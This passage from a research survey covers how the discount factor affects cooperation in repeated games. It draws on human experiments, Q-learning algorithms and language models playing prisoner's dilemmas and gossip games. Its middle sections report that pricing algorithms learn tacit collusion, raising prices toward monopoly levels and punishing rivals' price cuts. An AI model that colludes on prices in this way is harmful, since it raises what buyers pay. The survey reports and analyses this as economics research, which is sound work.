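With two players, this is the usual formula. The table uses the experiment's basic payoffs, for which g and ℓ are both 1. The last column gives the basin at the experiment's δ of 0.9983, as a probability for each other player separately.

| Players | Equilibrium threshold | Risk-dominance threshold | Basin of "always defect" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.667 | 0.002 |
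| 3 | 0.50 | 0.800 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.889 | 0.12 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.970 | 0.28 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.996 | 0.45 |

Subjects could change their action at any moment, and each match ended at a random time, after 60 seconds on average. Across all payoffs, cooperation fell steadily with group size, from 57 percent of the time in pairs to 13 percent in groups of nine. Pairs and groups of three learned to cooperate more as the session went on, but larger groups did not, and their members hardly ever all cooperated at once.

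The thresholds in the table do not fully explain this, since δ was above all of them. But the δ of 0.9983 is based on rounds of a tenth of a second, and people cannot react that fast. If they need a full second, δ is about 0.983, which is below the risk-dominance threshold for nine players but above the one for six.

Raising ℓ from 1 to 2 reduced cooperation by about 9 percentage points on average, although it does not change the equilibrium threshold. This supports the view that people worry about being the only one to cooperate.

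In other sessions, subjects could use a slider to choose any level of cooperation between none and full. Cooperation was much lower than with two options, even in pairs. Bernheim and Dasgupta had shown that small steps can sustain some cooperation where an all-or-nothing choice sustains none, but too few players were willing to raise their own level first and wait for the others to follow.

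## Learning algorithms with a built-in discount factor, 1996 to 2026

Unlike most people in experiments, a learning algorithm applies a constant δ, because its designer writes δ into the learning formula. Researchers can therefore test whether two such algorithms learn to cooperate when δ is high enough, even though neither is programmed with any concept of threats or equilibria.

Most of this research uses Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989 for a single decision-maker. Tuomas Sandholm and Robert Crites applied it to the repeated prisoner's dilemma in 1996.

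### The Q-learning update

A Q-learning algorithm keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for each action a in each situation s. The number is its current estimate of the discounted payoffs from taking that action and then acting as well as possible. If the algorithm remembers only the last round, a prisoner's dilemma has four situations and two actions, so the table has eight numbers. After each round the algorithm updates just one of them, for the situation it was in and the action it took:

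new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [payoff + δ × highest Q in the next situation]

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far each new experience moves the estimate. The discount factor appears once, as the weight on all payoffs after the current round.

Suppose an algorithm with δ = 0.75 replaces one of the traders. Both traders were honest last month, and this month the algorithm cheats and gets 5. Its highest estimate for the next situation is 4, the value of permanent mutual cheating, so the bracket is 5 + 0.75 × 4 = 8. If the old estimate was 10 and α is 0.15, the new one is 0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × 8 = 9.7, and repeating the experience moves it closer to 8. The estimate for honesty approaches 3/0.25 = 12, so the algorithm learns to be honest. At δ = 0.4, the estimates approach 5.67 for cheating and 5 for honesty, so it learns to cheat. If the other trader plays grim trigger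 and the estimates are accurate, the algorithm's choice changes at the usual threshold, δ = 1/2.

To get accurate estimates, the algorithm has to try actions that look bad, so it usually picks the action with the highest estimate but sometimes explores by choosing at random. In most studies, exploration gradually falls to zero during training. A single algorithm in a stable environment will find the best strategy if it explores enough. When two algorithms learn by playing each other, neither faces a stable environment, and no general proof exists that they will converge, or that they will reach an equilibrium if they do.

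### Pricing algorithms

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) is the founding study of collusion by such algorithms. Two simulated firms sold similar products, and a Q-learning algorithm with δ = 0.95 set each firm's price. Each algorithm could choose among 15 prices, from slightly below the one-shot equilibrium price to slightly above the monopoly price. It based its choice on both firms' prices in the previous period, so it had to learn a value for each of the 15 prices in each of 225 situations, or 3,375 values in total. The algorithms could not communicate, and nobody instructed them to collude. Training ended when neither algorithm's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods, which usually took several hundred thousand periods or more.

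Calvano and colleagues measured the result as a profit gain, which is 0 percent if the firms earn the one-shot equilibrium profit and 100 percent if they earn the monopoly profit. The gain averaged 85 percent across 1,000 sessions with their main settings.

The profit gain fell smoothly as Calvano and colleagues lowered δ, to 16 percent at δ = 0.35. Up to 12 percentage points of that could come from the price grid, which did not include the exact one-shot equilibrium price. With grim trigger, the firms could sustain the monopoly price at any δ above about 0.40, but profits began to fall well before δ got that low. Below 0.35 the gain rose again slightly, which theory does not predict. Calvano and colleagues think this happened because δ also affects how fast the algorithm learns.

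Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, trained the same kind of algorithm 1,800 times at six values of the discount factor δ. Their collusion index is the profit gain written as a fraction.

| δ | Runs | Mean collusion index |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 500 | 0.20 |
| 0.30 | 200 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 200 | 0.23 |
| 0.70 | 200 | 0.34 |
| 0.90 | 200 | 0.57 |
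| 0.95 | 500 | 0.65 |

The index had hardly changed at δ = 0.5, which is above the grim trigger threshold. Most of the increase came between 0.7 and 0.95. The index at δ = 0.95 is lower than the 85 percent in the original study, perhaps because Eschenbaum and Meylahn stopped every run after a million periods, when the algorithms were still exploring a little. They found a similar rise, from −0.03 at δ = 0.1 to 0.56 at δ = 0.9, with a second learning algorithm and five prices.

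When δ gets very close to 1, the profit gain starts to fall again. The incentive to collude does not get weaker, and Calvano and colleagues attribute the fall to a well-known failure of Q-learning. In the traders' example, permanent honesty is worth 60 at δ = 0.95 and 3,000 at δ = 0.999. At the higher value, the payoff from a single month is a tiny part of each estimate, so the algorithm needs a great deal of experience to correct a wrong one. Because δ in these algorithms affects learning as well as expressing a preference, a lack of cooperation at δ = 0.999 does not mean that the threat of losing future gains is too weak.

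### What happens after a price cut

High profits alone do not show that the algorithms deter cheating. To test whether they do, Calvano and colleagues forced one algorithm in each trained pair to cut its price for a single period, then let both follow the strategies they had learned.

The other algorithm responded by cutting its own price. From one of the most common starting prices, it cut by about 13 percent whatever the size of the original cut. Prices then climbed back gradually, and the punishment usually ended after five to seven periods. In more than 95 percent of cases, the forced cut lowered the discounted profits of the firm that made it, typically by 3 or 4 percent. After a small cut, both algorithms then charged less than the price that had triggered the punishment, which would not happen if prices were simply drifting back to their earlier level.

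These punishments resemble Abreu's stick and carrot, but they are milder and end more slowly. Calvano and colleagues never observed grim trigger. They explain that an exploring algorithm eventually defects by chance, and grim trigger would then trap both algorithms in a long punishment. Eschenbaum and Meylahn found similar results in a version of the game with three prices, for which all 101 equilibria are known. A permanent punishment protects a high price in 27 of them, but their algorithms almost always learned to return to high prices after a deviation.

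The algorithms learned strategies that were close to an equilibrium but did not always form one. In about half of the sessions, each algorithm's behaviour was a best reply to the other's strategy. On average, an algorithm lost only 0.2 percent of its possible payoff. Subgame perfection was very rare, since it requires a best reply in all 225 situations, including many that hardly ever came up in training.

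### Changing demand and changing rivals

Calvano and colleagues also made demand vary randomly from period to period, and the algorithms had to set prices before seeing it. The average profit gain fell from 85 to 80 percent with moderate variation and to 70 percent with larger variation. The algorithms' profits were noisy, but they faced an easier problem than Green and Porter's firms because they saw each other's prices exactly and never had to guess whether a rival had cheated. Calvano and colleagues did not test lasting shocks to one firm's costs, which could leave a rival unsure whether a price cut it saw was cheating or a response to lower costs.

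The gain fell more, to below 60 percent, when one firm entered and left the market at random, staying for 1,000 or 10,000 periods on average. The algorithms reached an equilibrium in fewer than 10 percent of sessions, and they punished cheating so mildly that it was often profitable.

The gain was 64 percent with three permanent firms and 56 percent with four. Part of this fall is again due to how much the algorithms have to learn. Adding a third firm increases each algorithm's table from 3,375 numbers to about 50,000, and when Calvano and colleagues let three algorithms explore for longer, the gain rose to nearly 75 percent.

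The algorithms also learned to collude with the partner they had trained with and not with others. When Calvano and colleagues paired algorithms that had trained separately, the gain dropped to about 20 percent. With further training, it recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time. Eschenbaum and Meylahn did not let the new pairs learn any further, and the index fell from 0.65 to 0.14. All of these algorithms had the same discount factor, δ = 0.95, but they colluded a great deal or very little depending on whether they had trained together.

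### Algorithms and people in the same game

*Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compared Q-learning algorithms with people in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs were T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12. Kasberger and colleagues combined three values of the reward R with four values of δ and trained 1,000 pairs of algorithms, each with a one-round memory, for each of the twelve combinations. Training stopped once neither algorithm had changed its strategy for 100 million rounds, or after a billion rounds at most. They measured cooperation over the next 1,000 rounds. For the human data, they used earlier experiments and added four new ones with 240 participants, whose games ended at random.

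Each cell in the lower part of the table gives the cooperation rate of people first, then that of algorithms.

| | R = 32 | R = 40 | R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium threshold | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Risk-dominance threshold | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| δ = 0.50 | 8%, 0% | 21%, 0% | 45%, 3% |
| δ = 0.75 | 19%, 0% | 60%, 0.35% | 68%, 31% |
| δ = 0.90 | 36%, 9% | 80%, 39% | 89%, 66% |
| δ = 0.95 | 52%, 38% | 83%, 55% | 88%, 60% |

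People cooperated more than the algorithms in all twelve cases, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. Like people, the algorithms generally cooperated more when δ or R was higher, and they never cooperated in the one case where cooperation could not be an equilibrium. But to cooperate, they needed a δ much further above the thresholds than people did. The gap was largest at δ = 0.75 and R = 40, where people cooperated about 60 percent of the time and the algorithms 0.35 percent, even though δ exceeds both thresholds.

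Kasberger and colleagues suggest that this gap exists because people and algorithms learn differently. People have a lifetime of experience with cooperation and can guess what a partner intends. An algorithm starts with nearly arbitrary numbers, and it only loses by cooperating until its partner happens to reward cooperation.

### More exploration

More exploration can reverse the comparison between algorithms and people. In the main runs, the algorithms visited each number in the table about 20 times through random exploration alone. Kasberger and colleagues also ran a version with about 1,000 visits. At δ = 0.95, the algorithms then cooperated slightly more than people, at 85 percent against 83 for R = 40 and 91 against 88 for R = 48. In most other cases, exploring more made them cooperate less. Their cooperation rate fell from 39 to about 20 percent at δ = 0.9 and R = 40, and from 38 to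 8 percent at δ = 0.95 and R = 32.

The strategies they learned help explain this. Algorithms that explore a lot mostly cooperate through "win-stay, lose-shift", which cooperates if both players did the same thing in the last round and defects otherwise. After a single defection, both players defect once and then return to cooperation. In normalised payoffs, a player who defects gains g now and loses 1 in the next round, so the strategy deters defection only if

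δ ≥ g

One round of punishment deters defection only if δ is at least g, the gain from defecting divided by the loss a round later. For R = 48, g is 0.09, and for R = 40 it is 0.67. For R = 32 it is 2.57, so one round is never enough. Kasberger and colleagues describe win-stay, lose-shift as an equilibrium at R = 32 and δ = 0.95, but a player who defects there gains 18 and loses only 7 a round later. This is consistent with their finding that 92 percent of the algorithms that explored heavily in that case learned to always defect. The condition does not fully explain the results, because it also holds at R = 40 and δ = 0.75, where the algorithms that explored heavily did not cooperate at all.

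People almost never use win-stay, lose-shift. In the four new experiments, variants of tit for tat and grim trigger made up 83 to 95 percent of the strategies that Kasberger and colleagues estimated. The algorithms sometimes learned tit for tat, but hardly ever learned grim trigger when they kept the same partner. When Kasberger and colleagues instead rematched algorithms at random within groups of ten, as experimenters do with people, grim trigger became the main cooperative strategy. One possible reason is that a new match ends the punishment, so a chance defection no longer leaves the players defecting permanently. But cooperation was much lower overall and stayed below 10 percent unless δ was 0.95 and R was at least 40.

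### Cooperation without punishment

With moderate exploration and R = 48, the most common strategy at δ = 0.9 and 0.95 was a previously undocumented one that Kasberger and colleagues call "win-shift, lose-shift". It cooperates only if both players defected in the last round, so two algorithms that use it alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The share of algorithms that learned it grew from 56 percent at δ = 0.9 to 64 percent at δ = 0.95, which is why the cooperation rate fell slightly as δ rose.

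Two players who use this strategy do not punish each other for defecting. If one of them defects in a round when both should cooperate, that player gets 50 instead of 48. In the next round both defect, as they would have done anyway, and then both cooperate again. Defecting therefore raises that player's total payoff at every δ, so the strategy is never an equilibrium.

The algorithms can still learn to cooperate. Two algorithms that always defect keep lowering their estimates for defection until their estimates for cooperation are higher. If both switch at about the same time, cooperation brings each of them 48, which raises their estimates for it further. Neither learns what it could gain by defecting alone, because each updates only its estimate for the action it took, and the other was switching too.

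Algorithms can cooperate even without memory. An algorithm with no memory cannot punish its partner for defecting, so constant defection is the only equilibrium. Kasberger and colleagues cite three studies that nevertheless found cooperative outcomes. One of them, by Martino Banchio and Giacomo Mantegazza, traces these outcomes to an accident in which the two algorithms' estimates become linked and they periodically cooperate at the same time. In another, by John Asker and colleagues, prices quickly fell to the one-shot equilibrium when the algorithms also updated their estimates for actions they had not taken. In an early simulation of firms choosing quantities, Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak found that algorithms restricted output more when they had no memory and ignored the future. Calvano and colleagues point out that this looks like a failure to find the best strategy.

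High prices or frequent cooperation are therefore poor evidence that future payoffs affect an algorithm's choices. The evidence for real deterrence in the pricing study comes from other tests. When Calvano and colleagues removed the algorithms' memory, the profit gain was only slightly above what the price grid could produce. The gain was also small at δ = 0, where no threat can work. With memory and δ = 0.95, the algorithms punished price cuts severely enough to make them unprofitable.

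Eschenbaum and Meylahn looked for evidence of punishment without forcing price cuts. For each trained pair of algorithms, they mapped where play goes next from each of the 225 situations. If the algorithms punish deviations, many paths should pass through the same low-price situation before they return to the usual prices. In the most collusive runs at δ = 0.95, the paths back from nearly all the other situations typically passed through a single one. The correlation between such bottlenecks and profits was 0.73 at δ = 0.95 but only 0.06 at δ = 0.1. Profits above the one-shot level at low δ thus seem to have little to do with punishment.

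Results in the prisoner's dilemma were more mixed. Where cooperation was most attractive, more than half of the algorithms with moderate exploration used a strategy that does not deter defection. With heavy exploration, most of the cooperation came from a strategy that deters defection.

### Algorithms that never stop exploring

Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin have raised a related objection, that collusion in these simulations depends on exploration ending. The algorithms may stop experimenting while prices happen to be high, and what looks like a punishment may be left over from the learning process. Firms that want to adapt to a changing market would also have reason to keep exploring.

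Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, therefore studied algorithms that explore at a constant rate. These never settle on one strategy, so the question becomes how much of the time they spend cooperating. Meylahn and Schäfer reasoned that a pair leaves a strategy when chance reverses the order of two estimates, which is most likely where the estimates are closest. With very little exploration, the smallest advantage of following win-stay, lose-shift is δ − g in normalised payoffs, and the advantage of defecting against a constant defector is ℓ. Cooperation should therefore last longer than defection if δ > g + ℓ. If the algorithms choose at random in a fraction ε of rounds, the condition, written in terms of g and ℓ, becomes

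δ > 2(g + ℓ)/{(1 − ε)[2 − ε(2 + g + ℓ)]}

For payoffs of 1, 0.8, 0.1 and 0, the equilibrium threshold is 0.22 and the risk-dominance threshold is 0.30. If the algorithms explore in 10 percent of rounds, this condition requires a δ of 0.54. The traders cannot meet it at any δ, because their g and ℓ add up to 1.5.

Meylahn and Schäfer tested the condition on 13,680 combinations of payoffs and settings, with δ between 0.55 and 0.85 and 200 million rounds per run. The condition predicted well whether cooperation or defection would be more common, scoring between 0.85 and 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect and a rule that always gives the same answer gets at most 0.5. Grim trigger again hardly appeared.

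The condition is less reliable at higher δ. Kasberger and colleagues tested it with algorithms that kept choosing at random in at least 5 percent of training rounds. For R = 48, the condition then puts the boundary for lasting cooperation at a δ of about 0.74, and cooperation did rise from 16 percent at δ = 0.75 to 84 percent at δ = 0.9. For R = 40, it rules out lasting cooperation at any δ, but the algorithms cooperated 74 percent of the time at δ = 0.95. Both studies show that cooperation can survive constant exploration if the payoffs are favourable enough, so fading exploration cannot fully explain it.

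### Training without a discount factor

Some newer algorithms have no discount factor δ. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, trained pricing algorithms to maximise their long-run average profit per period. The algorithms used neural networks instead of a table, so each experience also changed their estimates for similar prices.

Frick dropped the discount factor for two reasons. First, if prices change every half hour, a δ of 0.99 per period gives a payoff a year away a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁷, and no real firm discounts that heavily. A realistic yearly discount rate would put δ so close to 1 that Q-learning stops working properly. Second, when an algorithm uses a neural network to estimate values, maximising discounted profit is no longer a well-defined problem.

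The algorithms took about 50,000 periods to reach prices above the one-shot equilibrium, compared with about a million for Q-learning. If a period is an hour, 50,000 periods is still nearly six years. Profit gains ranged from 10 to 60 percent and averaged about 30 percent.

To find out whether the algorithms deterred cheating, Frick forced one of them to undercut the other for one period, as Calvano and colleagues had done. Judging whether the cut was profitable requires a discount factor to weigh the immediate gain against later losses, and the training does not supply one. Like Aumann's players, these algorithms give no weight to a one-time gain. Frick therefore used δ = 0.95 to allow a comparison with the earlier study, and calls this "an entirely exogenous choice". At that value, 36 percent of the tested price cuts were unprofitable, and most of the others gained at most about 1 percent.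 The unprofitable share had been higher early in training, at 41 percent, but prices were then still close to the one-shot equilibrium and there was little to gain from undercutting, so the test is informative only when prices are high.

The choice of δ can determine whether a price cut is profitable. Suppose a cut raises a firm's profit 20 percent above normal for one period, and the rival's response then keeps it 3 percent below normal for the next seven. The discounted losses total 17.2 percent of one period's normal profit at δ = 0.95, which leaves the cut profitable, but 20.2 percent at δ = 0.99, which makes it unprofitable. The two algorithms behave identically in both calculations, so an analyst who reports only one gives a conclusion that depends partly on the assumed δ.

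## Language models told the chance of another round, 2023 to 2026

Researchers can set δ for a Q-learning algorithm by changing one number in its formula, but for a large language model they have to state it in words. They write a prompt that gives the payoffs and the chance of another round, ask the model for a move, add the result to the prompt and ask again. They can then check whether the model cooperates when the stated chance is above the equilibrium threshold and defects when it is below.

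*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026), for example, uses the traders' payoffs and gives a 70 percent chance of another round. Against grim trigger, cooperating is then worth 10 in total and defecting about 7.3. A player unsure whether the other uses grim trigger or always defects should cooperate if the chance of grim trigger is at least 27 percent. The models can also exchange messages, and their prompt includes a warning that either may occasionally act by mistake. It gives no error rate, so the exact threshold for this version is unknown.

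Language models are trained on a lot of writing about the prisoner's dilemma, so many experimenters disguise the game. The prompt in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), for example, labels the two actions blue and yellow.

Early experiments did not test the effect of δ. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play finitely repeated games. In a finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, backward induction rules out cooperation at any δ.

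### Stopping chances of 10, 25 and 75 percent

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered language models in tournaments like Axelrod's. Most began with 24 players: two copies each of ten programmed strategies, such as tit for tat and grim trigger, and two copies each of a Google and an OpenAI model. In each of five phases, every player played every other. Between phases, strategies that had scored above average gained copies at the expense of the rest. The payoffs were the same as the traders', so the equilibrium threshold was 1/2. The prompt stated the probability that the match would end after each round and instructed the models to maximise their total score.

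| Chance of stopping | δ | Cooperation by Gemini 2.5 Flash | Cooperation by GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 2% | 96% |

Gemini cooperated slightly less when δ fell from 0.9 to 0.75, and almost never when δ was below the threshold. GPT-4o mini cooperated most when δ was lowest. In the tournament with a 75 percent stopping chance, Gemini grew from 2 players to 16, while GPT-4o mini had no players left by the third phase.

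Shorter matches alone could explain most of the rise in GPT-4o mini's cooperation, though Payne and Alloui-Cros describe its play in that tournament as unconditional cooperation. At all three stopping chances, GPT-4o mini almost always cooperated after mutual cooperation, but only 15 to 19 percent of the time after being cheated. A player with this strategy cooperates more often when most matches end after one round, because it rarely has a chance to retaliate. With the 75 percent stopping chance, GPT-4o mini was cheated and then played another round only six times, and it retaliated in five of them. It seems to have used much the same strategy throughout, without adjusting to δ.

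The models also explained each move before making it. In a sample of about 3,200 explanations from all seven tournaments, two of which used older models, Google's models mentioned the length of the game about 95 percent of the time and OpenAI's 76 percent. One of GPT-4o mini's explanations noted the 75 percent chance that the match would end, but recommended cooperating to build trust in case it continued. Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that such reasoning shapes the models' decisions, though the evidence within each tournament is mixed. When the chance of stopping was 25 percent, Google's models cooperated in 63 percent of sampled moves when they mentioned the length of the game and 82 percent when they did not. At 10 percent, the two figures were almost the same.

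They also argue that the models can't simply repeat what they have read when the stopping chance varies. But the rule that a short future favours defection is in the literature, so a model could have learned it there.

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, with small models that their developers have since replaced. The opponents changed from phase to phase and differed between tournaments, which also affects how often a model cooperates. They tested no values of δ between 0.25 and 0.75, so their results don't show at what value Gemini switched to defection.

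### Asking for a whole strategy

Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, avoided the problem of changing opponents by asking each model what it would do in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. They asked each question 50 times. The answers give a complete strategy for a player who remembers only the previous round. They again used the traders' payoffs and named the actions L and R.

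When told only that the game would last several rounds, four of the five models always cooperated in the first round, and the fifth, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did so 41 times out of 50. Pal and colleagues then stated a stopping chance of 1, 10, 20 or 50 percent, so δ ranged from 0.99 down to the threshold of 1/2. Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 did not change their behavior. Gemini 2.5 Pro became less likely to cooperate in the first round and after mutual cooperation. GPT-5 became less likely to cooperate after it had cheated and after mutual defection. GPT-4o's answers varied without a consistent trend.

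A model can ignore δ and still play an equilibrium strategy. Llama used grim trigger at all four values of δ, and grim trigger is an equilibrium at each of them. Gemini and GPT-5 responded to δ in the direction that theory predicts, but none of their strategies was an equilibrium at any of the four values.

Claude used a strategy called Forgiver, which defects once after being cheated and then cooperates again. Anyone who cheats Forgiver and defects again during the punishment gains 2 now and loses 2 in the next round. Cheating therefore raises a player's discounted payoff at every δ below 1, so Forgiver is an equilibrium only if players do not discount. Win-stay, lose-shift has the same weakness with these payoffs because g is 1.

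In another test, Pal and colleagues varied the equilibrium threshold by setting R = 10, S = 0, T = 10 + x and P = x, which makes the threshold x/10. As x rose, Gemini moved from win-stay, lose-shift to a version of grim trigger that starts by defecting, and GPT-5 moved from Forgiver towards constant defection. Most of the cooperative strategies were equilibria only for x up to 5. This fits strategies that punish for a single round, because g = x/(10 − x) exceeds 1 when x is above 5.

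When Pal and colleagues added a sentence telling the models to maximise their own points, Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini switched to defecting almost always. This sentence had a larger effect than any stopping chance, even though the original prompt already said that each player's reward was its total number of points.

### The same partner and changing partners

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared repetition with other ways to make cooperation worthwhile. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. The games were a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game, and the traveler's dilemma, in which two players each name a price and the player with the lower price does better. The researchers prompted every model to maximise its own points.

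When the models played each game only once, the newer ones nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned first. Only GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in most games. In the repeated version, the prompt gave an 80 percent chance of another round and showed the results of the last three rounds. On a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 the payoff if everyone cooperates, the average payoff rose from 0.07 in the single-round games to 0.59 in the repeated ones. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which users switch to the models that earn more, the average rose to 0.99, as models that cooperated with each other displaced the rest.

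Repetition therefore has a large effect on these models. In the prisoner's dilemma, Tewolde and colleagues also tried δ values of 0.7 and 0.9 and found that repetition worked about equally well at each value. They describe this as a replication of Pal and colleagues' result, although two of the five models in that earlier study did react to the chance of stopping.

With CoopEval's payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, g and ℓ are both 1, so the equilibrium threshold is 1/2 and the risk-dominance threshold is 2/3. All three values of δ are above both thresholds, but people still respond to δ in this range. The basin of "always defect" shrinks from 43 percent at δ = 0.7 to 11 percent at δ = 0.9, and in the pooled laboratory data a drop of that size is associated with about 35 percentage points more cooperation. But the models did better in the prisoner's dilemma than in the other games, and may have had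 little room to cooperate more.

Much of the gain disappeared when partners changed every round. When each model saw its new partner's recent actions, the average payoff across the four games was 0.32. When the prompt also described how that partner's earlier partners had behaved, the average fell to 0.23. Tewolde and colleagues prove that this fuller information can support cooperation in a subgame perfect equilibrium if δ is high enough. But the models treated partners with no history better than partners who had just cooperated, so a model earned little by cooperating. The models also cooperated slightly more when δ was lower, the opposite of what theory predicts.

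### Discount factors of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.99

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, found that language models that never meet the same partner twice cooperate much more when they can gossip. In each meeting, a donor can give up 1 unit so that a recipient gains 5. The recipient then posts a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. Each model alternates between the two roles.

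Suppose every donor gives unless the recipient has a record of refusing. A donor who gives pays 1 now, receives 5 at the next meeting, pays 1 at the one after, and so on. With cost c and benefit b, the total is

−c + δb − δ²c + δ³b − … = (δb − c)/(1 − δ²)

A donor who refuses gets 0 from then on, so giving is worthwhile if the discount factor δ is at least c/b, which is 0.2 here. Zhu and colleagues tested one discount factor below this threshold and two above it. The table shows how often donors gave. In the last column the discount factor is again 0.99, but the prompt says that the game will last exactly 36 rounds.

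| Model | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.99 | Known end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1% | 97% | 98% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning | 0% | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 without reasoning | 27% | 90% | 94% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 4% | 36% | 69% | 0% |
| Kimi K2 | 52% | 65% | 73% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50% | 62% | 60% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 24% | 1% | 94% | 54% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 100% | 99% | 96% |

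o4-mini came closest to the theory, with hardly any cooperation below the threshold and almost full cooperation above it. People who played against a known strategy in Duffy and colleagues' experiment responded much more gradually. DeepSeek's model followed the theory more closely at 0.1 when it reasoned first. Llama cooperated less at 0.5 than at 0.1, and GPT-4o mini cooperated almost always. Each figure averages only five runs, and some are very uncertain, with standard errors of more than 20 percentage points for Gemini at all three discount factors.

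The models also needed to agree on what the messages meant. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with an unexplained 0 or 1, o4-mini's cooperation at δ = 0.99 fell from 98 to 20 percent. It rose to 99 percent once the prompt explained that 1 meant approval and 0 a warning. This may partly explain why CoopEval's models did so poorly with changing partners, since their prompts listed past actions without saying how to judge them.

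### Why δ mattered in one study and not in the other

The two studies differ most obviously in the range of δ they tested. Tewolde and colleagues used only values at which cooperation was already an equilibrium, while Zhu and colleagues tested values on both sides of the threshold for equilibrium. Payne and Alloui-Cros's results for Gemini suggest that this difference matters. Gemini's cooperation rate fell by 8 percentage points between two values above the threshold and by 75 points when δ dropped below it.

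The prompts also gave δ different roles in the two studies. In CoopEval, δ was a fact about the game, the chance of another round, and a model had to infer that this chance should affect how much weight it gave to later payoffs. In the gossip study, δ was part of the goal. The prompt described the model as self-interested, far-sighted and rational, and instructed it to maximise its reward discounted by a factor such as 0.1. A model that defected at 0.1 was therefore following an instruction about how much to value later payoffs. This shows that it can calculate with a given δ, but not that it would infer and apply the right δ from its situation.

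Zhu and colleagues also helped the models by telling them to consider whether deviating at this step would improve their total payoff, and the standard prompt explained how to check for a subgame perfect equilibrium. Without that explanation, o4-mini and DeepSeek's reasoning model still cooperated fully at δ = 0.99, while Kimi K2's cooperation fell from 73 to 46 percent. That comparison does not show whether the models would still have defected at δ = 0.1 without the explanation.

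The choice of model also matters. GPT-4o mini kept cooperating in both the tournaments and the gossip study when δ was far below the threshold, although the games, prompts and opponents were quite different. Gemini 2.5 Flash responded strongly to δ in the tournaments, even though it was given no explanation of equilibria and δ was stated only as a stopping chance. These two cases suggest that the range of δ and the choice of model explain more of the disagreement than the hints do. To separate the causes, an experimenter would have to test the same models at several values of δ on both sides of the threshold, stating δ once as a stopping chance and once as part of the goal.

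### A known last round

Telling a model when the game will end also tests whether future payoffs matter. In the gossip study, all games lasted 36 rounds, and only the description differed. Seven of the eight models cooperated more when told that rounds would continue indefinitely than when told which round would be the last, most of them by at least 60 percentage points. GPT-4o mini hardly changed. However, the fixed-length prompts also included advice to use backward induction, which may have caused some of the defection.

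Pal and colleagues, who gave no such advice, told pairs of models that a game would last either "at least" or "exactly" ten rounds. All the models cooperated throughout when told "at least". When told "exactly", only GPT-5 defected, and only in the last round. Waiting until the last round to defect is the best reply to an opponent who retaliates but does not plan for the end, because defecting a round earlier would gain 2 and then lose 4. The other four models gave up a certain gain in the last round, when no one could punish them.

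In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) compared 25 models from seven developers across 38 games. Cooperation ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, and a model's developer was the best predictor of its cooperation rate. Over successive generations, cooperation fell from 50.3 to 1.5 percent among OpenAI's models and rose from 8.3 to 56.8 percent among Google's. OpenAI's 1.5 percent figure comes from GPT-5 Nano, a small model, so size may account for part of the fall. Even so, results for one generation do not reliably predict results for the next.

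In the last round of finitely repeated games, Anthropic's most capable models cooperated 57 percent of the time, while only about 10 percent of the students in Dal Bó's experiment did. The newest Google models cooperated until the last round and then always defected, as a player would if it cooperated only to get the other player to cooperate later. Fear of retaliation cannot explain cooperation in a known last round, so if a model cooperates there, an experimenter cannot assume that it cooperated earlier because it expected more rounds.

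These tests depend on what the prompt tells the model. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects an earlier version of the same study, which had described a game with a hidden length and a known maximum, although the prompts never mentioned the maximum. The models cooperated in 89 to 95 percent of their valid responses through round 15. This would have been a clear departure from equilibrium if the prompts had told them that round 15 was the last, but without that information it may have been equilibrium play for a game expected to continue.

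### Longer memories at a 99 percent chance of continuing

Even a very high δ does not guarantee cooperation. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of seven open models play four repeated games with a stated 99 percent chance of another round. They varied how many past rounds the prompt showed, from none to 80. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, a longer history reduced cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1 percent of the time when it saw two past rounds and 20.6 percent when it saw 80. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed at 95 percent or more at every history length.

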